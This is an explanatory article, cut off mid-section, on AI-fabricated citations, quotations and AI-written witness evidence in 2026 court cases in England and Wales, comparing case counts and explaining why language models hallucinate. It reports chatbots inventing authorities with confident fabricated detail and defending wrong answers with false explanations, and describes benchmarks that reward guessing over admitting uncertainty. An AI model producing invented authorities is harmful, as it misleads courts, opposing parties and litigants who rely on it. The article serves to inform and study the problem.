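# AI-fabricated material in court cases in England and Wales in 2026

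## The reported cases and the court terms needed to follow them

In 2026 judges in England and Wales repeatedly dealt with court documents that artificial intelligence (AI) had written or helped to write, some of which relied on law that does not exist. On 26 November the Guardian reported that undisclosed use of AI, or some other problem with an AI tool, had affected the proceedings in at least 25 court cases that year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (the Bureau), a non-profit news organisation in London, had found the cases by searching published judgments and shared its findings with the newspaper. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), published the same day on the website Bot Mutiny, summarised the article and relied on the Guardian's descriptions of the cases, not on the judgments.

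The problems took three forms. Some people cited invented law, meaning judgments or legislation that never existed. In other cases, AI wrote a witness's evidence. And some people used AI without telling the court, which can overlap with the first two problems but can also happen when nothing in the document is false. Many of those responsible were representing themselves. Others were solicitors and barristers, and one was a police officer, who had Microsoft's chatbot Copilot write a victim's account of how a crime had affected her.

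In a $21 million (£16 million) dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In a dispute between tax lawyers, the judge called the use of "generative AI hallucinations" "unacceptable". A junior solicitor researching insolvency law took a quotation from a chatbot that had presented it as Insolvency Rule 12.37(5), according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026), but the text was false. The Guardian also recalled a case from earlier in the autumn in which a state prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent decision when she chose to continue a prosecution. Bot Mutiny had covered that case in *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

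### Courts, tribunals and precedent

The United Kingdom has three legal systems, one for England and Wales, one for Scotland and one for Northern Ireland. The UK Supreme Court's *UK judicial system* attributes this arrangement to history. A count for England and Wales therefore leaves out incidents in the courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Supreme Court is the final court of appeal for most cases from all three systems.

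*Structure of the Courts & Tribunals system*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, outlines the routes that criminal and civil cases take through the courts of England and Wales. Every criminal case starts in a magistrates' court, and the more serious ones go on to the Crown Court, where a jury usually decides whether the defendant is guilty. Civil cases, in which one person or company makes a claim against another, usually start in the County Court, but claims above a certain value go to the High Court. The Court of Appeal is above these courts and has a Criminal Division and a Civil Division. The Supreme Court is above the Court of Appeal.

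The High Court heard the cases involving the oil companies, the tax lawyers, the junior solicitor and the prosecutor. Its Chancery Division handles insolvency, companies, trusts and tax. Its Administrative Court, part of the King's Bench Division, hears challenges to the decisions of public bodies, which is why a prosecutor's decision about a child came before it. The police officer's case went to the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal because the offender wanted to challenge his sentence.

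Tribunals are separate from the courts. Statutes set them up to deal with particular kinds of regulatory, disciplinary or administrative matter, according to *The courts and tribunals of England and Wales*, a guide from the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), which publishes reports of important judgments. Employment disputes have their own tribunals, and the First-tier Tribunal has chambers for tax, immigration and social security, among other subjects. Some tribunals also cover Scotland or Northern Ireland. Tribunal judges have also encountered AI-fabricated material. In February 2026 a London tribunal reprimanded two lawyers who had used AI to draft documents full of errors. The tribunal warned that hallucinated citations send judges on a "fool's errand" in search of cases that do not exist, as Lennox reported in *Judge Rebukes Solicitors For Using AI To Cite Fake Cases* (2026).

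An invented case can do harm in an English court because courts there rely so heavily on real ones. Parliament makes most of the law by passing statutes, but judges make some of it too. When a senior court decides a disputed point of law, it sets a precedent that other courts must later follow or apply, as ICLR explains in *What is case law?*. A higher court's decision is "binding on a court lower than it", in the words of the textbook writer David Kelly. Precedent is meant to give people in similar situations similar results. An "authority" is a judgment or statute that lawyers cite to a court to support a point of law.

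Judges do not know every past judgment, so they rely on the two sides to show them the relevant ones. ICLR explains in its *Knowledge* pages that precedent "depends entirely on the court being made aware of the earlier decision". Invented authorities reach judges in the same way. Suppose one side in a County Court claim cites a Court of Appeal ruling that settles the dispute in its favour. The judge must follow the ruling if it is real, but may also follow it if a chatbot made it up and nobody looks for it. The other side would then lose because of a rule that no court ever laid down. One hopes that somebody usually does look, but this still takes up the judge's and the opposing lawyers' time, since confirming that a judgment does not exist takes longer than finding one that does.

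People usually look up a judgment by its neutral citation, the official reference that the court gives it. In *R v Jerome Gibson* [2026] EWCA Crim 1302, the case of the police officer and Copilot, 2026 is the year, "EWCA Crim" stands for the Criminal Division of the England and Wales Court of Appeal, and 1302 is the judgment's own number. High Court references begin with "EWHC" and end with the division or specialist court, such as "(Ch)" for Chancery or "(Admin)" for the Administrative Court. ICLR's *Neutral Citation* lists all the codes. The system dates from 2001 and makes a genuine judgment easy to find, but a chatbot, or anyone who knows the pattern, can produce a reference that looks genuine. The nonexistent decision in the prosecutor's case was cited as *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which has a year, a real court and a number in the right order.

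A false citation is a reference to an authority that does not exist, or to a real authority that does not say what the person citing it claims. Anyone can catch the first kind by searching for the reference in a database, but they have to read the judgment to catch the second.

### Lawyers, prosecutors and people without lawyers

England and Wales divide legal work mainly between solicitors and barristers. Solicitors usually deal directly with the client, work out what the case is, handle the paperwork and write to the other side. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court, in a particular area of law, or in both. A client normally goes first to a solicitor, who instructs a barrister if the case needs one, though some barristers accept clients directly. The family barrister Lucy Reed (2026) notes in *What's the difference between a barrister and a solicitor* that all of this has exceptions.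 Some solicitors argue their own cases, and a third group, legal executives, often train on the job and do much of the same work as solicitors.

When solicitors and barristers work on the same case, several people may handle a false citation without checking it. A junior may do the research, a more senior solicitor may sign the letter, and a barrister may repeat the point in court, each assuming that someone else has checked it. The professional rules make little allowance for this. All lawyers must be honest and act in their client's best interests, but Reed stresses that their duty to the court comes first, and a lawyer who cannot continue without misleading the court must withdraw from the case. Lawbore's *Solicitor or barrister?* names the professions' regulators as the Bar Standards Board for barristers and the Solicitors Regulation Authority for solicitors.

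The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) is the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. According to the CPS, the police investigate, while it advises them, decides the charge in all but minor cases, and prepares and presents the case in court. Its head is the Director of Public Prosecutions, so challenges to its decisions often have that title in the case name. CPS lawyers rely on legal authorities at two stages, first when they decide whether someone should face trial and later when they argue in court. The false citation in the child's case came from the first stage, in the written record of the decision to continue the prosecution.

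A litigant in person is someone who conducts a court case without a lawyer. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Advice for Litigants in Person*, the term can also apply to a company or other organisation. These litigants have to find the law for themselves, and no professional regulator oversees them. The judiciary's official advice to judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), accepts that a chatbot may be the only help some of them get, and adds that they rarely have the skills to check what it tells them about the law. Under this guidance, judges who suspect that a litigant has used a chatbot should ask what checks the litigant made and explain that the litigant is responsible for whatever goes before the court.

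### Legal argument and evidence

In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, consulted on whether lawyers' use of AI to prepare court documents needs rules. It sorted the documents into four groups, which Mosby sets out in *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*. Two groups present a side's case. Statements of case set out what each side claims, and skeleton arguments summarise the legal points an advocate will make at the hearing. The other two, witness statements and expert reports, are evidence, which the court uses to decide what happened.

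A witness statement is a signed written account of facts within the witness's own knowledge. It ends with a statement of truth, in which the witness confirms that they believe the contents are true. Criminal courts also receive victim personal statements, in which victims describe in their own words how a crime affected them. The judge may consider these when passing sentence. The police officer had Copilot write a victim personal statement.

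AI causes different problems in different types of court document. Anyone with access to a legal database can check the judgments and statutes cited in a skeleton argument, because they are either public or do not exist. No database records what a tenant saw in her kitchen on a particular morning. The court has her account and the other side's questions to her. If a chatbot chose the words, or added a detail that she signed without much thought, the judge may be unable to tell. This is presumably why the Civil Justice Council concentrated its proposals on evidence. It suggested that lawyers should have to make a declaration essentially only where someone has used AI "to generate evidence on which the court is being asked to rely", in the words Whittaker quotes in *Court documents and AI*.

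### What the AI terms mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, and in some cases images, sound or computer code, in answer to a written instruction called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot run on large language models, which have learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word in a sentence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary explains to judges that a public chatbot puts together the words its model predicts to be most likely, rather than looking up answers in an authoritative database, so its answers may be inaccurate.

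A hallucination is output that reads as fact but is false. The judges' guidance lists examples including made-up cases, quotations and legislation, misleading accounts of how the law applies, and factual mistakes. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* quotes a 2025 lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, drew attention to "fake quotations from real cases". These are hard to catch because anyone who searches for the case will find it. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a public list of suspected and confirmed false citations in the UK, writes that many people doubt whether the word "hallucination" describes what the software is really doing, and quotes an Australian federal judge on the point. English judges still generally use the word.

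The terms "AI-generated" and "AI-fabricated" are easy to confuse. AI-generated text is text that an AI wrote, whether or not it is true. AI-fabricated material is material that an AI invented, so the ruling, statute, quotation or fact does not exist. For example, if a tenant tells a chatbot that her heating failed on 3 January and that her landlord repaired it on the 20th, and asks for this in formal English, the paragraph she gets back is AI-generated and may be true. If she then asks for a court ruling to support her claim, the chatbot might offer *Harlow v Denby Estates* [2019] EWCA Civ 4410, in which the Court of Appeal supposedly held that any tenant who goes a fortnight without heating is owed compensation. That ruling is AI-fabricated, because there is no such case.

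Some coverage of the Bureau's count has blurred the difference between AI-generated and AI-invented material. The Russian technology site CNews, in *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026), reported that people had used information invented by AI in at least 25 court cases. That description does not fit the police officer's case well. According to Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, the statement that Copilot wrote drew on what the victim had said in her interview, and the main objection was to how the officer had produced it and what the officer wanted it to achieve. AI-generated text can also be a nuisance when nothing in it is false. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, complained to the Guardian that judges now receive "a rambling 60 pages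 from a commercial AI" where a lawyer would have written three.

Whether someone told the court about using AI is a separate matter from whether the material is accurate, and not mentioning it is not in itself misconduct. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, its leading judgment on false citations, the High Court called AI a potentially useful tool in civil and criminal litigation, for example in managing large disclosure exercises, in which the parties sort through the documents they must show each other. According to the judges' guidance of October 2025, lawyers who use AI responsibly have no reason to mention it, though this depends on the context. The imaginary tenant's evidence would still be true if she handed in her accurate paragraph without mentioning the chatbot, and telling the judge that a chatbot had found *Harlow v Denby Estates* would not make it a real case.

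## What the figure of 25 counts

The Bureau's figure combines false material and undisclosed AI use. According to Bot Mutiny, "undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools" affected at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026. A case could count because a barrister cited a nonexistent ruling, or because a chatbot wrote a witness's evidence and nobody told the judge. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't break the figure down, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 25 cases involved something false.

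"Affected" is also loose, because it covers cases in which the AI material made no difference to the result, such as the police officer's, where the Court of Appeal left the sentence unchanged.

### Which cases the Bureau could find

The Bureau searched published judgments, in which judges set out their reasons, so it will have missed many cases. A case appears in such a search only if someone, usually the judge or the other side, notices the fabricated material, the judge chooses to mention it, and the judgment is published somewhere the Bureau could search.

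Most civil claims end without a trial. If a landlord's solicitor cites an invented case in a letter, and the tenant's solicitor spots it and negotiates a better deal, no judge hears about it. When a judge does decide a case, the reasons may never be published, because judges often give them aloud at the end of a hearing and nobody publishes a transcript. Magistrates' courts seldom produce written judgments, juries in the Crown Court give no reasons for their verdicts, and the County Court publishes few of its decisions. The search therefore missed most of what happens in the courts that hear the most cases. Unsurprisingly, the cases the Guardian described came from the High Court and the Court of Appeal, which publish far more.

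The figure of 25 also leaves out AI use that nobody noticed. Bot Mutiny points out that the Guardian gave no figure for such use, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The count probably misses more in evidence than in legal argument, because a witness statement written by a chatbot may contain nothing that shows this.

These gaps all make the figure too low, which is why "at least" matters. The figure could also be too high. People misquoted judgments and mistyped references long before chatbots existed, and a judge who sees a false citation in 2026 may suspect AI when the cause was carelessness. Bot Mutiny does not say how sure the Bureau had to be before it counted a case.

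### How the claim changed in the retelling

Within two days, news sites in several languages had repeated the figure, and some changed what it measured. The headline and opening summary in CNews attributed the 25 cases to the whole United Kingdom and described them all as cases of invented information, although the article itself names England and Wales. The difference matters because judges in Scotland have also dealt with false citations. CNews also reported that the authorities do not disclose information about these cases. It may have misread "undisclosed AI use", since the Bureau found the cases in published judgments.

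The Greek newspaper *To Pontiki* referred in its headline to "dozens" of cases in "Britain" involving "inaccurate" AI-generated material. "Dozens" seems to have come from the Guardian, which has the word in its article's web address, and 25 is just enough to justify it. "Inaccurate" changes the meaning more, because undisclosed AI text can be accurate. The Arabic-language Khabar Agency kept England and Wales but wrote "about 25", which presents a minimum as an estimate.

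Other outlets narrowed the claim. The Ukrainian legal newspaper *Zakon i Biznes* reported that all 25 cases were affected by hidden use of AI and mentioned no other problems. *Soudní procesy v ohrožení?*, a report on the Czech site Novinky.cz, states in its headline that AI falsifies evidence and laws, but its summary refers more cautiously to "undisclosed or incorrect use".

Something similar had already happened when the campaign group Good Law Project credited Matthew Lee, the barrister who tracks false citations in the UK, with a figure of at least 43 other cases in which lawyers had relied on law made up by AI. But most of Lee's entries do not concern lawyers. When his list had 38 entries, 21 involved litigants in person and 10 involved lawyers, according to Barrister Magazine.

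### Matthew Lee's tracker

Lee's list is the obvious comparison for the Bureau's count, since it covers the same courts and many others. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee recalls that on 19 February 2025 he knew of only "2 or 3" UK cases and thought even that was significant. The list had reached 76 entries by 3 September 2026, the date of his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 by 28 October. He writes that he was wrong to expect the technology to improve enough by then for the problem to fade.

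His provisional breakdown of the 100 entries shows that most came from tribunals. Because there are 100, each percentage he gives is also the number of entries.

| Where the case was heard | Entries |
|---|---|
| Employment Tribunal | 24 |
| First-tier Tribunal | 21 |
| High Court | 17 |
| Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal | 16 |
| UK Intellectual Property Office, including appeals | 7 |
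| County Court | 5 |
| Family Court | 3 |
| Sheriff Appeal Court (Scotland) | 2 |
| Court of Appeal | 1 |
| Employment Appeal Tribunal | 1 |
| First-tier Tribunal for Scotland, Tax Chamber | 1 |
| Sheriff Court (Scotland) | 1 |
| Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal | 1 |

Some of this pattern must come from differences in what each body publishes. The Upper Tribunal's *Immigration and asylum chamber* register lists 45,871 decisions online, including many that it marks "unreported". Anyone looking for false citations can search all of them. The County Court publishes much less, so its five entries are poor evidence that false citations are rarer there.

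Lee also sorted the entries by who was responsible. He attributed 64% to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers or law-firm teams, and classed the other 18% as mixed or unclear. The litigants in person include companies without lawyers and lawyers representing themselves. Some entries were hard to place, for instance where an adviser had prepared the documents for someone who then appeared alone.

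He warns that the total includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or broke professional rules. The total counts "research entries, not necessarily unique judgments", and one judgment can deal with more than one incident. According to Gatehouse Chambers, a set of barristers, the Upper Tribunal decision [2026] UKUT 81 covered two separate false-citation cases, so it would count as two in a list of incidents but one in a list of judgments.

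### Why the two counts can both be right

The Bureau's count seems to conflict with Lee's. The Bureau found at least 25 cases in 2026 alone, whereas only about 26 of Lee's 100 entries come from the courts of England and Wales, and those span the whole period of the list. Of these, 17 concern the High Court, five the County Court, three the Family Court and one the Court of Appeal. The total assumes that none of the High Court or County Court entries comes from Northern Ireland, which has courts with similar names.

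The two lists cover different things, though. Lee collects AI-related errors and false citations, including some that may have nothing to do with AI. The Bureau looked for problems with AI tools and counted undisclosed use as one. A witness statement that a chatbot wrote without inventing anything fits the Bureau's description better than Lee's. The Bureau's findings also appeared four weeks after Lee reached 100, which left time for more judgments.

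Both totals could be correct. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 15 of Lee's 26 court entries date from 2026 and the Bureau found all of them. If it also found four judgments from the following four weeks, and six cases in which someone had used AI without saying so but had made no error of the kind Lee lists, its total would be 25. The real overlap could be much smaller, and only a case-by-case comparison of the two lists would show its size.

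Bot Mutiny's account of the claim also doesn't make clear whether the Bureau counted tribunals as courts. If it did, 25 looks low, because Lee has 61 entries from the Employment Tribunal, First-tier Tribunal and Upper Tribunal together, although some are from earlier years and some from Scotland. If it did not, 25 is rather high compared with Lee's 26.

In either case, adding the two totals together would count many cases twice.

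### Databases covering other countries

The best-known international list belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher who teaches data analysis to law students in Paris. He started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By late May 2025 it had 116 cases from 12 countries, according to Willison's blog (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

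Charlotin's entry rules are stricter than the Bureau's in one respect. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, and excludes what he calls the "necessarily wider" universe of false citations and AI use in court documents. A court must normally have found or implied that someone relied on such content, though he includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. The police officer's case would probably not qualify under these rules, because the main complaint was not that Copilot had made things up.

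Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in the database on 12 October 2026, or 68%, were from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get, so the share does not reliably show which country has the bigger problem. People without lawyers account for 885 of the US entries, or about 59%, close to the 64% in Lee's list.

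Vaquill also found that the AI tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. Most of the records therefore do not show which tool produced the error, and in some of these cases the court only inferred that AI was involved. Lee's suspected cases have the same problem.

The Upper Tribunal decision with two incidents has a 2026 neutral citation, but Charlotin dates it to 17 November 2025. A count of 2026 cases could therefore reasonably include it or leave it out.

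Charlotin is not alarmed by his total. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. The total of 2,334 is small compared with the number of documents that courts around the world receive. But it includes only cases that came to light and that he then found, so he can be right about the scale of the problem only if the number of cases missing from it is also small.

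### Why faster growth need not mean more errors

Lee's list grew by 24 entries in the 55 days between 3 September and 28 October 2026, or about three a week. Over the previous year and a half, it had grown by about one a week. The faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that false citations became three times as common.

The 24 entries show how quickly Lee recorded cases, not how often people made the mistakes. He published 13 of them together on 28 October. His article *38 UK cases involving hallucinations (AI or otherwise)*, on the Doughty Street Chambers website, explains that his 38th case was the 38th he had found, not the 38th to happen. Lee had also warned in *Counsel* magazine, when he knew of 31 UK cases, that writing them up takes time and that some incidents may go unidentified or unreported. The list grows faster when he has time to write up more cases and when judges have learned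 to check citations.

By contrast, Charlotin's figures for the same period fell. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. However, the fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks, and the earlier ones may still rise. His total rose by 150 between 12 October and 23 November, but he had only 117 cases for the fourth quarter. If the published totals were up to date, at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first, so the fall may well be real, but it is too early to be sure of its size.

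The rate of false citations is the number of documents containing one divided by the number of documents that parties filed in the same courts over the same period. To measure the risk of using AI, a researcher would divide the number of documents in which AI caused a false citation by the total that AI helped to prepare. Nobody has that total, partly because so many people do not mention their use of AI.

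The same count can correspond to very different error rates. If two tribunals each found 20 documents with AI-fabricated citations in a year, a tracker would show 20 entries for each. But if people had used AI for 2,000 documents in the first and 20,000 in the second, the rates would be 1% and 0.1%. Lee's figure of 64% for litigants in person has the same limitation. Litigants in person might make more mistakes than lawyers, or they might file more of the documents in the places he searches, and he says his figures do not establish comparative rates of error.

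Dividing Lee's 16 Upper Tribunal entries by the 45,871 decisions in the immigration register does not give a reliable rate of incidents. The result is about one in 2,900, but many of those decisions predate ChatGPT, the register covers only one of the Upper Tribunal's chambers, and the 16 entries include only incidents that somebody noticed.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations had appeared in 2025 alone. The audit searched the references directly for ones that did not exist, so it did not depend on readers complaining. The same approach would give a better count for the courts. Researchers would check every authority in a random sample of skeleton arguments and other legal documents, and report how many were false. England and Wales has no public archive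 of everything that parties file, so researchers would need the courts' help.

The courts could also collect the figures themselves. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own search with other trackers to count more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, and discussed software that would check citations for judges. A court that ran such a check on every document it received would know how many citations it had tested and how many could not be found. A person would still need to read the real judgments to check whether the parties had described them accurately.

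## Invented cases, statutes and quotations

False citations fall into four kinds: invented cases, misused cases, invented quotations and invented statutes.

An invented case is a judgment that no court ever gave, like the *R v J* that the prosecutor relied on. Sometimes the reference is real but belongs to a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", cited with a volume and page number that belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone who searches for that reference will find a judgment, and has to check the names to see that it is the wrong one.

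A misused case is a real judgment cited for something it does not decide. In a Pennsylvania lawsuit in 2025, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that claimants must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from. According to Liu and colleagues, the judgment does not deal with that question.

An invented quotation is a passage attributed to a real judgment that does not contain it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from an American court filing, which attributed the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable" to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case exists and the reference is correct, but the sentence does not appear there. A lawyer who knew the *Zubulake* judgments might not suspect it, because it is close to what they discuss.

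An invented statute is an Act, section or rule that does not exist, or false wording for one that does. One example is the text that a chatbot gave the junior solicitor as Insolvency Rule 12.37(5). The Act or set of rules is often real, which makes the invented text look plausible.

Misused cases are the easiest to miss, because they pass both a database search and a search of the judgment for the quoted words.

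Verma's experiment suggests how large the difference is, at least for software. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and altered some by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. Fourteen AI set-ups then judged whether each source supported the point. They caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case was unrelated. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in the court opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the right topic, and a hurried lawyer could easily do the same. However, a wrong page is only a stand-in for a misused case.

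Some false citations are human error. Liu and colleagues list 17 slips that their software found in American appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. One brief cited "Fuentes v. Shervin" instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*, another gave volume 216 instead of 276, and a third quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the judge had written "jurisdiction of all". Correcting one letter or digit usually leads to the real case, which helps to distinguish a slip from an invention. When a real case is misused, it is harder to tell whether AI was responsible, because advocates also stretch judgments to fit their arguments.

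### Why language models invent authorities

A language model without access to a database predicts the words of a citation as it predicts any other text. It learns the regular pattern of a neutral citation from the judgments, textbooks and articles in its training data, but the number cannot be worked out from the parties' names. A model can only get the number right if it has retained it from training.

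In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts of this kind, using birthdays as their main example. They asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their theory puts a lower limit on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

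The theory rests on a comparison between writing and sorting. Suppose the model's own probabilities are used to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − calibration error

The last two terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and when the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in its training text. In that case, a model that misclassifies 10% of statements will make errors in about 20% or more of what it writes. Citations seem to fit these conditions, since each case has one correct number and thousands of incorrect ones.

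Suppose the tenant from the earlier example asks the model for a court ruling on flats without heating. Legal writing usually names an authority after stating a rule, so the model is likely to continue with a case name. If its training text discussed a suitable case hundreds of times, the model will probably name that case. Otherwise it may combine a believable landlord's name, a recent year and the code for the Court of Appeal into an invented case, such as *Harlow v Denby Estates*.

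The evidence fits this account. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that models hallucinate less about prominent cases than about obscure ones. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test built from 1,000 American judgments, found that models working without a database frequently gave plausible but incorrect authorities. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator who checked the models' essays found errors in 66.9% of references to precedents but only 14.8% of references to legislation. The difference is presumably because an article of a code appears in far more texts than any single judgment does.

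Once the model has named a case, the likely continuation is a summary of what the court decided. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that early models added false explanations to support their own wrong answers. When the researchers asked about those explanations separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows why asking a chatbot whether its case is real is a poor check.

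Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

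They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same 10% guess scores minus eight on average. They do not regard hallucination as inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

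Published judgments could add to the problem by naming fake cases. Lee quotes a tribunal judge who left the names of suspected fake cases out of a decision because an AI trained on the decision might cite them.

### What searching a database changes

Many legal research tools use a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of documents for ones that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes an answer from both. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam.

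A model that searches for sources before answering invents fewer cases because it can copy the name and number from a real document. It can still misuse cases, because the search may find the wrong document or the model may misdescribe what the court decided. Much of this searching works by similarity of wording, but a judgment's legal relevance also depends on which court gave it, when, and whether it is still good law.

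Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's research tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the claimant's name was Luther. The link led to a genuine judgment, so in a narrow sense the citation was not a hallucination. In another answer, the tool cited a real, valid case but drew from it a legal test that the US Supreme Court had since abandoned.

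*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same shift, from tools that made up whole citations to tools that cite real but outdated or incomplete documents. Better search would solve only part of this problem. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, researchers gave three models the correct documents. The models still scored 75% to 80% for keeping to what the documents supported, and 58% to 63% for accuracy. Some of the unsupported statements were harmless background, but others applied the wrong legal test or were attributed to the wrong document.

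The user's question can also cause the error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) found high error rates on questions that contained a false assumption. For example, a tenant who asks which case entitles her to compensation after 14 days assumes that such a case exists. A good answer would correct her, but a tool that doesn't detect the mistake will wrongly cite the nearest case as support.

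### Error rates in late 2026

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test introduced in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of admitting that it did not know. It calls this share the "hallucination rate". According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, which the firm tested in September 2026 at the model's maximum effort setting.

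The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model fails on 40 questions out of 100, a rate of 51% means it gave about 20 wrong answers and admitted it did not know the other 20. A rate of 92% means it gave about 37 wrong answers. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. The lowest rate on the firm's list of evaluations, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

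None of this measures how accurately models cite legal sources. A model that often guesses about history may search a database when asked for a case, and a cautious model may still misread a judgment.

Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the responses. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% in the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024 and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match, so the figures leave out misused cases and invented quotations. At 6.57%, a document with 20 citations would contain about 1.3 false ones on average.

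*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models. That is fair for the models tested, but the newest is a year old, and its rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. Newer models also put more citations into each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

Das and colleagues tested systems that search before answering, using eight combinations of search method and model, on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported statement ranged from 8% to 48%. GPT-5 had an error in 20% of its data protection answers with one search method and 36% with the other, so the search software can matter as much as the model. These were research systems built partly on old models, not products that law firms buy.

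Independent figures for commercial products are scarcer. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. People still quote those numbers, but LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study "old and outdated" and says the tools are now much better. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both companies have since released new products, LexisNexis's Protégé and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Even so, in April 2026 an American court found mistakes in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. LexisNexis has also changed the title of a blog post to promise "Trustworthy" rather than "Hallucination-Free" citations.

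Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a comparison from 2025, is more encouraging. Three legal research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without AI answered 200 questions on American law, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, against 71% for the lawyers (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds*). The legal tools scored 76% for the quality of their sources, ChatGPT 70% and the lawyers 68%. An answer could lose marks for citing too little, so these scores don't measure how often citations were false. The comparison also did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted.

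None of these tests used English case law, so they don't measure how often AI tools make errors when used by a solicitor in London or a tenant with a free chatbot.

### How to check a citation

Suppose a tenant trips on an uneven path outside her block of flats. In her skeleton argument, she claims that a landlord is liable for such a path even if nobody has told him about it. She cites a real case, *Edwards v Kumarasamy* [2015] EWCA Civ 20, with an invented quotation from the judgment.

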